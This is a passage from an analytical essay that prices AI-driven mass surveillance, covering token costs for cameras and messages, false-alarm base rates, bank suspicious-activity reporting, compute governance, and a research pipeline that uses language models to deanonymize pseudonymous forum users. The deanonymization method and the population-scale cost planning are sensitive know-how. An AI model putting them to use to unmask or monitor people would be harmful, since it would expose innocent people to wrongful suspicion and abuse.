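A person reading 250 words a minute would need 18 minutes a day to read the same messages, which would cost about $2,190 a year at the guard's wage. The gap is similar for phone calls. Listening to ten minutes of calls a day would cost about $1,200 a year. Transcribed by software, those calls come to around 2,000 tokens a day, and Luna would read a year of them for 73 cents, plus the cost of transcription.

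Reading text is cheap because there is so little of it. Patel's camera produces about 1,300 times as many tokens in a year as this person's messages do. Reading the messages of 335 million people would cost $0.9 billion with Luna and $4.7 billion with GPT-5.5. These totals count most messages at least twice, once for the sender and once for each recipient, so an agency could roughly halve the cost by removing the duplicates.

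*From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that Luna, the cheaper model, beats GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks and trails it on the other 14. Luna does well on professional and agentic work, but on a test of recalling details from very long texts it scores 41.3% against 81.5% for GPT-5.5. That weakness matters for monitoring because a remark in one message may be meaningful only when read with another from three weeks earlier. Having the model reread the previous 30 days of messages every day raises the cost to about $66 a year with Luna and $332 with GPT-5.5. Carrying forward a running summary of 1,000 tokens would add only 37 cents with Luna, but the model couldn't use anything the summary omitted when it read the next day's messages.

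Published average prices can be misleading when estimating the cost of monitoring. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) uses a blended price of three parts input to one part output, which is reasonable for an index but wrong for monitoring, where the model reads a lot and writes little. For Luna, that blend comes to $2.25 per million tokens. The job in the table costs about $1.15 per million, so using the blend would nearly double the estimate.

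### Does the price fall tenfold every year?

Patel argues that the $30 billion cost will soon fall, because a given level of AI ability "gets 10x cheaper year over year". He expects it to be $3 billion after one year, $300 million after two, and perhaps less than the cost of remodelling the White House by 2030.

The tenfold rule dates back to at least 2024, when the venture capital firm a16z noted that the price of matching GPT-3's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens in three years. This is a 1,000-fold drop, or tenfold a year. The price of matching a higher score, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, had fallen about 62-fold since March 2023.

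Later measurements of how fast prices fall differ widely. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, and warned that the fastest drops might not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which takes account of models that use more tokens, and found that it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for the best-value models. Grouping models by their score on one science test, it found that the price fell about 31-fold a year in the strongest group and 1.7-fold in the weakest. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year.

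Zhu finds a much slower decline. Using posted prices for thousands of models, he estimates that the price per token, adjusted for rising capability, fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the decline came in 2025, mostly in a few months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano went on sale. His index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the estimate for so short a period is very uncertain.

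The estimates disagree partly because the studies track different things. Epoch AI and a16z track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. The first approach seems more relevant to a surveillance agency, which would buy the cheapest model that works. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above each of two fixed capability levels, and it fell by only 37% a year for one level and 57% for the other. As Zhu notes, the other studies cover different periods and thresholds. Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate goes back to 2023 and measures the cost of completing a task. Zhu had too little data to establish that this cost had fallen.

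The choice of rate matters more than anything else in a forecast. Applied to Patel's $31.5 billion, the different rates give:

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, September 2026 | $2.4 billion | $186 million | $1.1 million |
| 10-fold | Patel | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end for best-value models | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
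| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, weakest models | $18.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 1.67-fold (40%) | Zhu | $18.9 billion | $11.3 billion | $4.1 billion |

The slow rates of price decline look more plausible for cameras. Prices have fallen fastest for abilities that were recently at the frontier, as smaller models caught up. Describing a camera frame is a modest ability, which Patel says a model priced at ten cents per million tokens already has. That starting price is also near the bottom of the market. Four more years of tenfold annual falls would bring it to a thousandth of a cent, a thousand times below the cheapest model in Du's data. Du's trend for cheap models, which isn't adjusted for quality, is a halving every 1.1 years, with individual prices scattered widely around it. In February 2026 Epoch AI suggested that models below a certain size probably lack strong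 general abilities, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones. If so, some of the measured price decline would not carry over to tasks like describing a grainy picture of a car park at night.

The tenfold rule is a better guess for work that needs one of today's best models, such as connecting hints across a year of somebody's messages. The price of such work could fall quickly as cheaper models become able to do it.

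Prices might also stop falling for a while, because AI chips need a lot of memory, which is in short supply. According to sources gathered in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), contract prices for memory rose by 80 to 90% in a single quarter going into 2026. The chairman of SK Group, which owns one of the largest memory makers, expects the shortage to last until 2030.

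A list price can also be higher than the cost of running a model. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, interviewed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, put the cost of computing at $10 to $15 million per megawatt and said that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. A government with its own data centres could avoid a markup like that. It would probably save less on open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that competition keeps the prices of those models closer to cost, since any company can offer them.

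For budgeting, a sensible central case is that the price of simple monitoring falls 40% a year. The fast case is a tenfold fall each year, and the slow case is no fall. Anyone worried about abuse should give the fast case more weight than a budget officer would.

### Watching everyone, all the time

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts a price on a system far more intrusive than using AI to monitor existing cameras. To defend against technologies that would let a few individuals cause mass destruction, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", a name he says is deliberately Orwellian. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions and upload everything they record. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious feeds go to a monitoring station staffed around the clock. An officer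 there can question the wearer through the tag, or send a drone or the police.

If the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, he writes, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an illustration, and he doesn't derive it from the price of anything. He gives no figure for GDP either, but the percentage is easy to check. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019:

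7.7 billion × $140 ≈ $1.08 trillion

World GDP that year was roughly $87 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the cost 1.2% of GDP. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for generally lower prices in poor countries, GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the cost was 0.8%. Bostrom's claim holds only at purchasing power parity. With today's population of about 8.3 billion and a market-rate GDP of roughly $120 trillion, $140 per person would come to just under 1%. But some of that growth in GDP is inflation, which would have raised the $140 as well.

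The right measure depends on what the money buys. Chips, cameras and cloud computing cost much the same everywhere, so the market exchange rate is right for them. Wages vary by country, so purchasing power parity is fairer for the staff of the monitoring stations. A world total also doesn't show who would struggle to pay. In the United States, with a GDP of about $90,000 per person, $140 is 0.16% of income, but in a country with $1,000 per person it is 14%.

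The $140 looks low at current prices. At Patel's frame rate and price, a tag with one camera costs $315 a year in tokens. Spent entirely on tokens, $140 would buy one frame every 22 seconds from that camera, with no sound. But Bostrom had live video in mind. One frame a second from the same camera costs $3,154 a year, so the token price would have to fall more than 22-fold to bring this within $140. That would take about 16 months at Patel's rate of price decline and six years at Zhu's.

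Staff are a bigger obstacle, because their wages don't fall with the price of tokens. At $20 an hour, keeping one officer on duty around the clock for every 1,000 people costs $175 per person per year, more than the entire $140. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that some of the work could go to the public. The system would send an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens, and pass it to the authorities if at least ten thought it needed investigating. With a five-minute clip, each alert would take more than eight hours of people's time. Those hours are part of the price of monitoring even if they appear in no budget, much like the unpaid hours of the Stasi's informers.

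Bostrom also thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes and cutting spending on police, courts and prisons. It might recover some of its cost that way, but he gives no figures, and the saving depends on the system working "as advertised", with few mistakes by the AI or the officers.

### What the token price leaves out

Patel's cameras don't feed into a single system that a government could plug a model into. In a February broadcast on AI-enabled cameras in American cities, WBUR (2026) ran through some of those that a commuter passes: traffic cameras, doorbell cameras, security cameras in stations. They have different owners, and many record only to a box in a back room. Suppose that connecting a camera costs $100, spread over five years, and $5 a month for data. Those are invented prices, but they add $80 a year per camera, and AI does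 nothing to reduce them:

| Per camera per year | Token price today | After a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $315 | $32 |
| Connection and data | $80 | $80 |
| Total | $395 | $112 |

The tokens have become ten times cheaper, but the total has fallen only by a factor of three and a half. Another tenfold fall in token prices would bring the total down to $83, and further falls would barely reduce it.

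The owners may also refuse. Patel says that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider, and that the government may buy and read such data in bulk without a warrant. This is too broad, because in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant for a person's historical location records held by a phone company. But the government can still buy or request much other data at low legal cost. Where the law requires a warrant, the cost per person includes an officer's time to write the application and a judge's time to read it, which could easily be a hundred times $2.81.

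Encryption is a harder limit for messages. When an app encrypts them from end to end, the company that carries them cannot read them. The watcher then has to break into a phone, seize it, or get the manufacturer to install scanning software on every device. The first two are expensive and work on one person at a time. Scanning on the device would be cheap per person, but it requires a law or a cooperative manufacturer. A cost estimate for reading messages should therefore state what share of them the watcher can read. Records of who wrote to whom, and when, often remain available even if the content doesn't.

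The next missing cost is joining the data. A note that a man in a red coat passed a camera at 4:10 is of little use until something connects it to a name, a phone or a car. Matching records across databases requires common identifiers and somebody to correct discrepancies like those between the Stasi's card index and its database. Language models can help with the matching, which adds token costs, but they can't supply an identifier that nobody recorded. Monitoring also still requires engineers, auditors and people to act on the results.

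Storage is one omission that hardly matters. At 100 kilobytes a frame, a year of Patel's frames from one camera takes up about 315 gigabytes, which would cost $16 at the 2011 price of a bare disk.

### Whether there are enough chips

Patel's estimate assumes that the price of tokens stays the same however many the government buys. The cameras in his estimate would produce 10 billion tokens a second. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google was processing about 1.2 billion a second across all its products this spring, and all providers together about 5 billion. The government would be buying twice as many tokens as the rest of the world, so the list price would be unlikely to stay the same.

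The hardware could handle this, however. Epoch AI estimated how much work the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could do with a large open-weight model. For short requests, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second while processing 160 billion tokens of input, sixteen times the input needed for the cameras. This rough estimate is for text rather than pictures, but it suggests that Patel's system would take around 6% of those chips. At one frame a second, it would take more than 60%.

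Bostrom's tags are beyond present capacity. One camera for each of 8.3 billion people, sending a frame every ten seconds, would produce 830 billion tokens a second, five times what all those chips could process. A frame every second would take 52 times their capacity. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, and its *Data Insights* for November 2026 report that capacity for the long, multi-step tasks that AI agents do grew 4.6-fold over the past year. At the slower rate, there would be enough chips for a frame a second in a little over three years, but only if nobody used them for anything else, and demand has been growing about tenfold a year.

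Monitoring text takes hardly any computing power. Under the assumptions used earlier, reading the messages of all 335 million Americans once a day takes about 25 million tokens a second, or 2% of what Google already processes.

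## How accurate AI monitoring is, and what its false alarms cost

Having a cheap model read a year of one person's messages costs about three dollars, but this is of little use if the model is inaccurate. It can miss real cases or raise alarms about innocent people. *Recall* is the share of real cases that a system catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are right. A system with high recall and low precision finds most of the offenders, but it also flags so many innocent people that somebody has to investigate many of them to find the offenders.

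### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Some of the best evidence on accuracy comes from attempts to identify people who write online under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew who these users were because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised what each user had written, leaving in employers, cities, hobbies and opinions but removing names, handles, web addresses and anything else that would let a search engine find the person directly. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, then searched the web using this summary and either named someone or gave no answer.

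The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, so its precision was 90%. It gave up on nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost $1.50 to $6, including the money spent on failures. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours. They don't report measuring this, but three hours at the FBI's $50 an hour would cost $150.

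Two smaller tests on Reddit went less well. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics and got five wrong, and it identified 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice and got one wrong. Lermen and colleagues also tried it on interviews about AI with 33 scientists, which the company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of the scientists, and nine of the names look right, though nobody can fully check. The scientists were the only people in the agent tests whose identities somebody had really tried to hide.

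For larger tests, the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed procedure. First, a model condenses each account's posts into a list of revealing details. Software then converts these lists into numbers, with similar lists getting similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates. A model reads this shortlist and chooses the best match, or none. Finally, the system assigns each match a confidence score and drops any that fall below a threshold. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall.

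They compared this with a 2008 method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The table shows recall when 99% of guesses are right.

| Task | Candidates | With AI | 2008 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of a known LinkedIn user | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
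| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 10,000 | About 33% | About 0% |

The older method had help from a language model, which had already turned the posts into tables of attributes. The 45.1% is imprecise, since a separate test of the same method on the same 89,000 accounts gave 33%, but the gap between the older and newer methods is far too large for that to matter. Most of the improvement on the LinkedIn task came from having a model reason about the shortlist. Without that step, recall was 4.4%. The models were from late 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

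The film test scored low because nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. People who write a lot are much easier to find. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for users with one film in common and 48% for those with ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues attribute the change more to lower cost than to greater skill. The models use clues that a good investigator would also notice, but nobody could afford to assign one to every account. They credit the same observation to Robin Staab and co-authors, who showed in 2023 that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts with high accuracy. Inferring such traits is the first half of identifying an anonymous writer, and the newer experiments add the search for a name.

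### Easier targets than usual

People who link a pseudonymous account to LinkedIn aren't trying very hard to hide, so even after the researchers removed the link, these users had probably left more clues than a careful person would. The Reddit tests have a different weakness, because they split one person's account in two. Both halves are likely to sound alike, whereas someone with a secret second account may use it to talk about quite different things.

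Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts, because a well-calibrated system would abstain when the clues are thin. That may be so, but precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all. In most of their experiments every target had a match. In practice, many people have no public profile to find, and any name the software gives for them is wrong. The paper has a formula for this:

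precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match, and R is recall. W is the share of targets with a match for whom the system names the wrong person, and G is the share of targets without a match for whom it names anyone.

In the Hacker News test, every target had a match (π = 1), and the agent named the right person for 67% of them (R) and the wrong person for about 7% (W). If we guess that it also names somebody for 7% of the people who can't be found, precision drops from 90% to about 49% when one target in ten has a match, and to about 9% when one in a hundred does. Precision drops because fewer of the targets can be found, even though the agent is just as good at finding those who can.

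A system can keep its precision high by proposing a match only when its confidence is high. The researchers tested this by adding 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They calculated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find at least 9% of the real matches at 90% precision.

This result rests on a small sample. To be that precise when matches are so rare, the system could wrongly name a match for only about one in a million of the people without one. A test on 5,000 people can't measure a rate that low. The calculation works only if the system made no wrong guesses about those people, and that outcome is consistent with a true error rate as high as one in 1,700, which would put precision under 2%.

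### One violator per million people

The same problem affects any search for something rare. The *base rate* is the share of watched cases that are real violations. Suppose one person per million in a country of 340 million is breaking some rule, perhaps by using AI to work on a weapon, and software checks everybody once a year. It catches 90% of violators, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, is 1%.

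340 million ÷ 1 million = 340 violators

340 × 90% = 306 true alarms

340 million × 1% ≈ 3.4 million false alarms

About one alarm in 11,000 is right. For half the alarms to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 1.1 million, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall more than 10,000-fold. Even perfect recall would help little, adding only 34 true alarms.

How often the software checks people also matters. If it checks everybody daily and wrongly flags a random 1% each time, it will raise 1.2 billion false alarms a year, and 97% of the population will have been flagged at least once. In practice, it would flag the same people repeatedly, because their jobs or jokes resemble what it is designed to detect. That would affect fewer people but be much worse for each of them.

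The cost of following up an alarm can be estimated from American banks, whose staff investigate customers from their desks. In 2020 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) estimated that financial institutions spent $206 million and 5.4 million hours a year on reports of suspicious activity, or about $38 an hour, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to Update Methodology for Calculating Regulatory Burden of SARs* (2020). FinCEN later estimated that each report took 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, put the time at 21.41 hours based on a survey, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. One investigation therefore costs about $76 using FinCEN's estimate of the time, or $817 using the institute's.

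The higher figure is closer to the full cost. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports a complaint that FinCEN's estimate leaves out reviewing the alerts and turning some of them into cases, which can mean going through the customer's records and contacting the customer. But banks don't spend 21 hours on every alert, so $817 would be too high for a system that can dismiss most alarms quickly.

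Following up 3.4 million false alarms would cost $257 million a year at $76 each, or $2.8 billion at $817 each. The higher figure is three times the cost of reading everybody's messages with the cheaper OpenAI model, which would be about $0.9 billion. Follow-up at that level would also take 73 million hours, the full working time of 28,000 FBI agents. That is about twice as many agents as the bureau had when it was tracking 3,000 cars.

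### Ten thousand data centres

With the same software and error rates, 10,000 data centres would produce about 100 false alarms a year. An inspectorate could handle a visit for each one. No source gives a price for inspecting a data centre, but the IAEA's average cost of €55,000 (about $63,000) per nuclear inspection can serve as a substitute.

| | People | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Number watched | 340 million | 10,000 |
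| Violators (assumed) | 340 | 10 |
| True alarms | 306 | 9 |
| False alarms | 3.4 million | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.009% | 8% |
| Cost of following up one alarm | $76 to $817 | $63,000 |
| Total cost of follow-up | $257 million to $2.8 billion | $6.9 million |
| Cost per violator caught | $0.8 million to $9 million | $0.8 million |

Each follow-up costs far more for a data centre than for a person, but the total is much lower because there are so few data centres. The assumption of ten violators tilts the comparison in the data centres' favour, since it makes cheating a thousand times more common among them than among the people. If data centres cheated at the people's rate of one per million, there would most likely be no violators, and every visit would be a false alarm. The inspectorate would still spend only $6.3 million, which many governments would happily pay to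 confirm that nobody is cheating.

Missed cases matter more here, though. If the software misses one data centre out of ten, that one could hold enough chips for a dangerous training run, and inspectors won't find it if they only follow up what the software has flagged. An inspectorate could use some of its savings to visit a few unflagged sites at random, which would also let it estimate how much the software misses.

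### What banks have learned about cheap alarms

American banks have done something like this for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, they must send the government a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They must also file a suspicious activity report, generally for transactions of $5,000 or more that look like money laundering or another crime. Software raises most of the initial alerts, people review them, and police and other agencies can search the resulting reports in a database.

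Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN (2026). Butler's *More SARs, not better ones*, a Thomson Reuters commentary, gives a lower figure of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for 2025. Butler explains that such counts leave out corrections and follow-up reports on continuing activity, and that including them adds about 20%.

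The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks using 2017 data, gives the clearest view of the whole process. The banks employed 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with the Act. The last column shows the full $2.4 billion divided by the number at each stage.

| Stage | Number | Spending per item |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 16 million | $150 |
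| Suspicious activity reports filed | 640,000 | $3,750 |
| Reports that police followed up | About 26,000 | About $94,000 |

The last row is a rough estimate, because it applies the median follow-up rate of 4%, from the banks that kept records, to all 19 banks. The cost figures overstate what these reports cost, because the $2.4 billion also paid for 5.2 million cash reports and other duties. Police who find what they need in a report have no reason to contact the bank, so the survey will have missed some useful reports. Even if the true number of useful reports were five times larger, fewer than one alert in a hundred would have led to a useful report.

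Estimates of the national cost vary widely. In a June letter to FinCEN, Representative Warren Davidson and other lawmakers put it at $59 billion a year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) traces that figure to a 2023 study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products. The figure covers much more than writing reports. At 21.41 hours per report and $38 an hour, writing all 4.8 million suspicious activity reports would cost $3.9 billion, about 7% of the total. The rest must come from other expenses, such as checking new customers, software and training, or from exaggeration. In an analogy with AI controls, the $59 billion can therefore represent only the cost of the whole regime.

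How much investigators use the reports depends on what counts as use. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, 11.7% of the investigations opened in 2025 began with a report under the Act, while 88.6% had at least one report on their main subject, according to FinCEN. Anthony, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, used figures from earlier years to estimate that the service opened about 2,600 investigations and that 275 of them began with a report. FinCEN's percentage gives about 308. Anthony's number is lower because it appears to count only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 28.7 million reports of all kinds, but they cover only one agency. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to the reports, but FinCEN doesn't say how many of those cases the reports started.

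The reports therefore rarely help tax investigators identify suspects, but once investigators have a suspect, they usually find something on file. Anthony concludes that the police should get a warrant and ask the bank once they have a suspect. But a bank might not have noticed or kept the relevant details unless it had been required to report them.

Cash reports, which are filed whether or not anyone suspects a crime, get the least use. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to look at about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and removed at least 90% of the reports. An earlier GAO review cited FinCEN's calculation that doubling the thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious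 activity reports by 21% in 2018. Police agencies objected that they would lose intelligence. They pay almost nothing for an extra report, so they have little reason to agree to fewer.

Nobody can set the threshold well without knowing which reports were useful. Law enforcement agencies usually don't record this, so FinCEN can't tell the banks, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). FinCEN instead surveys its users, and 90% of those who answered last year said the data had helped them identify new leads. But people who find the database useless may not bother to answer. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reports that only 2 to 10% of those asked responded to earlier surveys.

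### Giving the follow-up to AI

Much of a desk investigation is reading and writing, which AI does cheaply. In the podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the finance writer Patrick McKenzie asks why the government wouldn't have AI read every suspicious activity report. He guesses that 99.99% of them go unread. That figure must be too high if police follow up on around 4% of reports, though sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads the majority.

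He is right about the cost. If each report and the instructions come to 2,000 tokens and the model writes a 200-token assessment, reading all 4.8 million reports would cost about $15,000 at the July price of OpenAI's cheaper model. But if the model marked 1% of them as promising, investigators would have 48,000 new leads. For comparison, the tax service's criminal investigators open about 2,600 cases a year.

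AI can also discard false alarms. In sanctions screening, banks check customers and payments against lists of people and companies they may not deal with. Real matches are extremely rare. Nineteen banks reported a median rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million. The usual software compares spelling, so it struggles to tell a harmless company from a sanctioned one with a similar name. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) tested whether language models do better. On average, the larger models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and detected 11% more true matches.

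The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower than the old software. Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve, therefore propose a cascade, in which the old software handles the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

If a 92% reduction carried over to the 340 million people, false alarms would fall from 3.4 million to 272,000, and following them up at $817 each would cost $222 million instead of $2.8 billion. The savings would far exceed the cost of the tokens, which is a few dollars per alarm. But there would still be almost 900 false alarms for each true one. The reduction also might not carry over, because another AI model wrote many of the test names and half of the 2,756 test pairs were true matches. Allen and Hatfield did not measure how much time the models would save human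 reviewers.

Adding checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second AI check has the same error rates as the first and reviews every alarm. If its errors are independent, 34,000 false alarms and 275 true ones remain, but if it repeats the first check's mistakes half the time, 1.7 million false alarms remain. A second model that reads the same messages is likely to misread the same joke. A check that uses new evidence, such as the person's job or what they bought, is much more useful. Human investigators normally look for such evidence, as did the agent that searched the web for Hacker News users.

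An agent like that could investigate all 3.4 million people for $3 million to $14 million at Lermen and colleagues' prices, if it had access to the records. More likely, AI would do part of the work. If it gathered the records and drafted the report, but a person still spent five hours on each case (an invented number) at $38 an hour, the total would be about $650 million. That cost depends on the human hours, which are hard to cut because interviews, searches and trials still take people. For data centres, software might rule out some of the 100 alarms by checking documents, but it can't enter a room to check for chips.

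Cheap follow-up can also increase the number of alarms. Butler expects AI agents to let small teams handle dozens of cases a week instead of a few. She quotes Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo and expects more reports but not necessarily better ones. The police would then have more to sort through. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) proposed a rule in April that is meant to make banks' programmes more effective. The lawmakers' June letter asked for the rule to encourage AI monitoring and raise the reporting thresholds. Encouraging AI monitoring without raising the thresholds would probably produce the flood of reports that Butler describes.

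### Who bears the errors

A bank that misses a money launderer can face a huge fine. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year. Richards says nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too many reports. Banks therefore file a report when in doubt, and the police and the customer bear the consequences. FinCEN's own budget is about $300 million, so most of the system's cost does not appear in the government's accounts.

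A customer may lose a bank account and never learn why, because banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report about them. Anthony counts such closures among the costs that FinCEN's annual review omits. In the Hacker News test, each of the 25 wrong answers identified a real person. In a police operation, those people would have come under suspicion for something a stranger wrote, without knowing they needed to defend themselves.

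Automating the follow-up makes this worse if it removes the person who would have noticed the mistake. The watcher can budget for an automatic account closure as nearly free, although the customer might spend weeks undoing it. If each of the 3.4 million false alarms took eight hours of an innocent person's time, valued at $20 an hour, the total would be $544 million a year. Having to compensate people for mistakes would shift some of this cost to the watcher and give it a reason to raise fewer alarms. However, a government that wants to harass its critics would find some of these errors useful.

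### Checking whether a proposal has counted the alarms

Proposals that ignore follow-up tend to give a price per person or site watched but no price per alarm. They may also give a single figure for accuracy, which means very little when violations are rare. With one violator per million people, software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9999% accurate. A proposal should give recall and the false-alarm rate separately, and state whether that rate is per day or per year and how common violations were in the test. If half of the test cases were violations, the precision measured there is almost useless for predicting precision in use.

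The number of investigators is often the easiest thing to check. Their time limits how many false alarms the system can afford:

highest affordable false-alarm rate = (investigators × hours each works per year) ÷ (hours per alarm × number watched)

If 500 investigators each work 2,000 hours a year and spend 21.41 hours on each alarm, they can keep up only if the software wrongly flags no more than about 0.014% of 340 million people a year, or one person in 7,300. Software that wrongly flags 1% would produce about 73 times as much work as they could do. The agency would then need about 36,000 investigators, much better software or a far quicker way to dismiss alarms. If the proposal provides none of these, most alarms will go unread, or the agency will act on them without checking.

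A proposal should also say who will record the outcome of each alarm. Without those records, the agency, like FinCEN, will have little idea how many of its alarms were worth raising.

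## Choosing whether to watch chips, models or people

Following up alarms costs far less for 10,000 data centres than for a whole population, so an enforcer can save more by choosing a smaller group to watch than by buying better software. The choice also determines who is watched, which could be a few companies or anyone with a computer.

The counts in this table are rough guesses.

| Target | What N counts | What the watcher has to see |
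|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | A handful of companies | Production and sales records |
| Large computing sites | Hundreds or thousands of sites | Power use, chip counts, perhaps logs of what the chips did |
| Finished models | Dozens of developers, unless copies have spread | The model, its test results, and who can use it |
| People | Everyone who uses AI or could train it | Messages, files and home computers |

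### What makes chips easy to watch

Sastry and colleagues' four reasons for regulating compute are that it is detectable, excludable and countable, and that few companies supply it. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, shows how much these properties help. The H100, Nvidia's top AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in a long run. In a year, one chip therefore manages:

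0.4 × 10^15 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 operations

The run needs 8,000 such chips for a year, or 32,000 for three months. With their servers and cooling, 8,000 H100s draw about 11 megawatts, as much as 9,000 American homes, so the local power company will know about them. At $30,000 each, they cost $240 million.

A government could also block the sale of that many chips, because the supply chain depends on a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips. Inspectors at a few factories could count nearly every new AI chip, though their count would miss those already sold, which will work for years.

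In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a general case for targets like this. He worries that technology may let one person with an ordinary share of the world's resources easily destroy the world. He thinks watching dangerous objects would provide most of the protection that mass surveillance would. He divides technology into "light", which is roughly what an individual or small group could easily get in 2017, and "heavy", which is everything else. People would be allowed to use light technology unobserved. They could also own heavy technology, but all access to it would be monitored, and they could not use it for mass destruction or to disable the monitoring.

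Christiano's proposal changes N in the cost formula from the number of people to the number of heavy machines. It also spares most people any intrusion, because they own no such machines. But it works only while mass destruction requires heavy technology. For AI, that depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and that amount keeps falling.

### How the target spreads

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of falling training costs. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The *performance effect* is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

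One illustration uses three groups with constant budgets: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with little money. A new capability first appears in the large investors' models. As efficiency improves, the companies can train a model that has it, and eventually the individuals and academics can too. By then the large investors have better models, so they keep their lead even though the original capability is widely available.

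The two effects matter for different rules. A rule about the most advanced models needs to cover only the leading developers, so N stays small. Those developers are also spending more, which widens the gap between them and the rest. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a rule meant to stop anyone from having a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, has to account for the access effect, so its N keeps growing.

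How fast it grows depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then modelled capability C as:

C = k·log F + b

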